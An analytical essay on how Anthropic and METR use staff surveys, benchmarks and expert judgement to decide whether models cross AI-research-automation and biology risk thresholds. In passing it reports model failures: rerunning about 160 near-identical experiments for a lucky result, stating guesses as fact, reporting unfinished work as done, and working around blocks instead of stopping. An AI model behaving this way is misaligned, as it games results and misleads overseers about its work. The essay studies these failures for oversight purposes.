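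Some forecasts cannot be checked because the rating they predict is dropped. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could manipulate people, but OpenAI removed that category from its safety framework in April 2025.

AI Forecast Ledger chooses "the loudest public predictions", and it found that only one of its five settled predictions had come true. Bold claims attract attention partly because they are unlikely, so this is weak evidence of how accurate experts are when someone asks them a careful question in private.

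Researchers who test AI on a random sample of neglected desk tasks could first ask a panel to predict how often current AI would succeed at each. Even 50 tasks would provide the first real evidence of whether experts can predict AI's performance on the tasks for which assessors most often need their estimates.

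## Expert estimates in AI developers' safety decisions

Before they release or rely on a model, AI developers also have to judge abilities that they cannot test well. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds and requires stronger safeguards for a model that crosses one. The company explains its decisions in system cards, long documents that it publishes with its major models.

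One threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. Such a model could speed up progress so much that methods for assessing and reducing risk fall behind. Until early 2026, a model crossed this threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic.

### When tests stop helping

Anthropic's tests on short research tasks could only show that a model was unable to replace a junior researcher. A model that passed might still be unable to do the rest of the job, so the tests were useful only while models failed them.

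That period ended around November 2025. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported a score of 0.604 on a set of research tasks, just above the limit of 0.6 for ruling the ability out. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had made one program run 427 times faster, which Anthropic thought would take a person more than 40 hours. The model did this with an experimental version of its scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. With the standard version, its best speedup was 190 times. Someone who knew the model only from ordinary use could easily have underestimated it.

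Outside testers had a similar problem. The tasks behind METR's original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. METR then built harder tasks, and in November 2026 it reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on those with checkable answers. Models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. The remaining work, such as choosing what to investigate, is much harder to score.

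Anthropic points out that even a good benchmark would not show how much AI speeds up research inside a company, so it asked its own staff.

### Three staff surveys

| Model and date | Staff asked | Question | First answers | Reported productivity with AI | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18, mostly very heavy users | Can it completely automate a junior researcher? | No: 18 | Median 2 times normal | Used alongside test results |
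| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16, from a wider range of roles | Could it replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools? | Unlikely: 11. Likely: 3. Already possible: 2 | Median 2 times normal | Main basis |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | Can it replace one now, or after three months of such work? | Already: 1. An even chance within three months: 4 | Geometric mean about 4 times normal | Minor |

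The November survey was the most careful of the three. Participants spent more than two hours testing the model on their own research tasks. Anthropic decided in advance to rule the ability out if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could automate a junior researcher and the median productivity estimate was below three times normal. Two participants called the model a near-complete replacement, with caveats, so the result depended partly on how strictly they interpreted "completely".

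Heavy users know the model well, but they may use it so much because their work is unusually easy to automate. Anthropic gave this reason for including other staff in February, but acknowledged that people with little experience of a model cannot judge it well.

In February, five of the 16 initially said that Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level researcher or probably would within three months. Several had also given answers that seemed to conflict with this, such as saying the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as 0 of 16, this time without a preset rule.

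In April, Anthropic did not follow up. It wrote that it suspected the numbers would fall if it did.

Without the follow-up, the two surveys gave almost the same result. Five of 16 people answered positively in February, and at most five of 18 did in April. Yet Anthropic considered Mythos Preview an above-trend advance, and staff reported much larger productivity gains. The replacement question may have been too crude to detect the improvement, or the samples may have been too small, since five out of 16 is compatible with a true share between 11% and 59% of staff.

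### The wording and the follow-up

Anthropic showed METR the February questions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey provided little evidence that the risk was very low.

The main problem was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher, the result would still have been 0 of 16. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

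Staff could also infer the expected answer from the survey's wording. The title included the safety level under consideration, and staff read in the introduction that Anthropic would use the survey as a main input for ruling that level in or out. The most important question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Contacting only the people who gave worrying answers can bias the result even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose that 30 of 100 employees believe a model can replace a junior researcher and 70 do not, and that one in five people in each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Then 38 employees answer "yes", but only 24 of them mean it. If the company talks only to those 38, it corrects the 14 mistakes and reports 24, missing the six people who believe the model can do the job but answered "no".

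METR did not think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It found that one of them had never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. The accurate result was therefore that 15 people thought it less than 50% likely and one had not answered. METR expected Anthropic to correct its risk report.

METR also doubted that staff could judge AI's effect on their own work, because the developers in its 2025 trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. METR considered the sample size a minor issue. A larger sample is possible, since Anthropic has surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they use Claude.

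METR still agreed that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a key field. That is good evidence, but much of it became available only after the release that the survey was supposed to inform.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar verdict in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He thought that Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing safeguards, but that its system for deciding this had "broken down". He added that other companies' systems were worse.

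### The burden of proof

Anthropic described the April answers as consistent with Mythos Preview being unable to replace an entry-level researcher. In *Claude Mythos the System Card*, Zvi objects that the company should have asked whether the answers ruled out the model being able to do so, and he thinks they did not.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on how readily staff would recognise such a model. Suppose that Mythos Preview could replace a junior researcher and that each employee had a 50% chance of noticing. The probability that at most one of 18 would say so is less than 1 in 10,000, so the survey would be strong evidence that the model could not replace a junior researcher. If each employee had only a 10% chance of noticing, the probability would be 45%, and the survey would be very weak evidence.

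Nobody has measured this recognition rate. It could be low, because most people use a model with the tools they already have and for tasks they already trust it with. The ability behind the 427-fold speedup, for example, appeared only when someone built better scaffolding.

### From surveys to daily experience

By April, Anthropic had also changed the threshold. A model now crosses it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress, for example by doubling its pace. A question about entry-level staff does not directly address either condition. Replacing the whole research staff is much harder than replacing a junior employee, although the acceleration condition could be met earlier.

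That second condition partly addresses another of METR's criticisms. METR had pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research by writing the code, running the experiments and analysing the results, even if people still chose the direction. An assessor who asked only whether AI could fully replace researchers would miss this speed-up.

In April, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer judged, mainly from the company's daily experience with Mythos Preview, that the model was not close to replacing researchers. Anthropic admitted that the basis for this judgement was "inherently difficult" to make clear to others, so it published examples of the model's failures. In one example, after an optimisation task, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, to get a lucky measurement.

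In June, Anthropic drew its examples for Claude Mythos 5 from 886 everyday uses. The model stated an unchecked guess as fact in 41 of them, reported unfinished or unverified work as done in 16, and worked around a block instead of stopping in 9. Claude searched the records for these problems.

Such examples show outsiders what kind of failure the company means, which a bare "no" from 16 employees does not. But Anthropic published no comparable count of mistakes by its junior researchers, who presumably also state guesses as facts. In a fairer comparison, reviewers would assess work by people and by AI without knowing which was which.

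By September, Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests were saturated and it saw early signs of possible acceleration. It had built a new test, CoBench, from problems that its engineers had already solved. The model receives the company's code, logs and messages as they stood at a past date and has to find the cause of a problem. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored lower. CoBench directly measures one part of the job, but the 85% figure is an expert estimate.

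METR also assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR had scores on 212 benchmarks, written answers from Anthropic, an interview with one of the company's researchers and ten working days to run a few tests of its own. The model did very well when it could measure its progress continuously, but less well than experts on open-ended research and conceptual reasoning. METR tentatively concluded that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. It also suspected that staff had overestimated when they said Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive.

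### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic also published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents. It grouped them into a hierarchy with 378 task types at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate Claude model rated each one on Epoch AI's proposed scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

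By this estimate, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

The figures provide a rough check on the February survey. If Claude led less than 1% of the work that month, the 11 people who doubted that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher were probably right about what it could do at the time. Their answers to the three-month question are harder to check, because Anthropic moved on to stronger models instead of spending those months on scaffolding for Opus 4.6.

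AI's lack of full autonomy in August does not show whether it could replace a junior researcher either. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, as junior employees do at many companies.

Claude can rate thousands of tasks, but using it as the rater has the same weaknesses as using language models to rate occupational exposure. Claude may also share blind spots with the model whose work it is rating, so having a separate copy do the rating is only a limited safeguard. Anthropic could check Claude's ratings by asking staff to rate a random sample of the same tasks.

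Another approach is to work backwards from output. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, if the new code was as good and concise as the old. For example, in a standard economic model where coding accounts for a third of research output and everything else stays the same, eight times the code doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

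Doubling researchers' output would not necessarily meet Anthropic's condition that AI double the pace of progress, because progress also depends on computing power and each additional improvement tends to take more work. Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview had less than doubled the pace, even though staff reported being about four times as productive.

### From test scores to real-world harm

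A complete test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons would itself be dangerous, so developers have to combine partial tests with expert judgement. Anthropic wrote in February that it was unsure how a model's help in an evaluation translates into real-world help, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

Such models divide a harmful project into steps and ask experts how likely each one is to succeed with and without AI. The ransomware study that used the IDEA protocol did something similar for cyberattacks. Breaking the problem down makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but it also magnifies disagreements. If a project has five independent steps, an expert who gives each a 50% chance of success implies a 3% chance for the whole project, while one who says 70% implies 17%, more than five times as high.

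Experiments can replace some of these guesses, though they need careful reading too. Anthropic asked experts with PhD-level knowledge to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task with a model's help, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18:

| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
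| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

There were fewer failures when users had more time, so the newer Opus 4.6 may have done worse than Opus 4.5 only because its users had one day less. Anthropic acknowledges that the different conditions may explain some of the differences in results.

The company had originally treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning sign. After more analysis and advice from experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the obstacles in a real laboratory. The change made the warning harder to trigger but did not alter the verdict on any of these three models. Even when a trial gives a clear numerical result, someone has to judge where to set the threshold.

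The laboratory trial with novices, published in February 2026, tested practical work directly. Access to AI made no significant difference, and the median forecast for the group with AI was about five times too high. A risk model that multiplied this forecast by its other inputs would have produced a final estimate about five times too high as well. But the trial used models from mid-2025 and people with little experience, so it provides little evidence about what an expert could do with a model from late 2026.

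In June, Anthropic said it gives less weight to impressive test scores because AI usually performs worse in practice than in evaluations. The novice trial supports this, but as a general rule, discounting high scores would also lead the company to discount one from a dangerous model. Besides applying this rule, Anthropic had experts try to get dangerous help from the model it was evaluating, and they found that it rarely questioned a flawed plan.

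### Employees with a stake in the answer

Anthropic's staff have an interest in the company being able to release its models, but this gave them less reason to say "no" in February than it might appear, because a "yes" would have had limited practical consequences. Crossing the threshold would have required a security standard that Opus 4.6 already met and a report arguing that the company had reduced the risks from the model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic had already committed to writing such a report for models more capable than Opus 4.5, and it wrote one for Opus 4.6.

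People who build a product may exaggerate how much it helps them, as METR suspects they did for Mythos Preview, but they may also find it hard to believe that it could replace them or their colleagues. Together, these biases would produce what the surveys found, which was high productivity estimates and few people expecting replacement. A model that is very useful but still cannot work alone would produce the same results.

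Outside reviewers have less at stake but depend on the company for access. METR reviewed the February survey under a confidentiality agreement that allowed Anthropic to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR wants future agreements to drop the general veto.

The best argument for asking employees is that they have evidence no outsider has. They use unreleased models every day on real research, over weeks instead of the hours that most tests allow, and they know which failures persist after repeated attempts to fix them. Postponing a release until there is a better test also doesn't avoid the risk from automated research if staff keep using the model, because that risk comes largely from use inside the company.

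### The cost of each kind of error

A developer can make two mistakes. It can treat a dangerous ability as distant when a model already has it, or add safeguards against an ability that the model lacks. If *M* is the avoidable harm from the first mistake and *F* the cost of the second, and *p* is the probability that the model has the ability, extra safeguards are worthwhile when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

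If a false alarm and a missed danger are equally harmful, the developer should act when *p* exceeds 50%. If missing the danger is 19 times as harmful, it should act when *p* exceeds 5%, and if 99 times, 1%. A survey whose lowest answer is "less than 50%" is therefore suitable only if a false alarm is at least as harmful as a missed danger, and few people would accept that assumption when the danger is a catastrophe.

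False alarms can delay useful products, take safety staff away from other work and make people less likely to believe the next warning. A company that holds back may also fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards.

Developers can depend less on the estimate by adding inexpensive safeguards before anyone is sure they are needed. Anthropic did this when it wrote the risk report for Opus 4.6. It did so again in biology, giving Mythos 5 broader safeguards than weaker models even though it judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold.

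This becomes harder as the safeguards become more expensive. If the safeguard were to stop training a model, *F* would be much larger. A developer that would write a report at a probability of 1% might reasonably stop training only at 25%, so it would need experts who can tell 1% from 25%. No panel has shown that it can do this for an untested ability, and in the February survey both answers would have counted as "unlikely".

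Estimates also become outdated quickly. If the share of research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, a judgement that was correct in February could have been dangerously out of date by August. Anthropic now repeats its assessment for each major model, but setting a fixed date for the next review would also help it catch improvements from better scaffolding for a model already in use.
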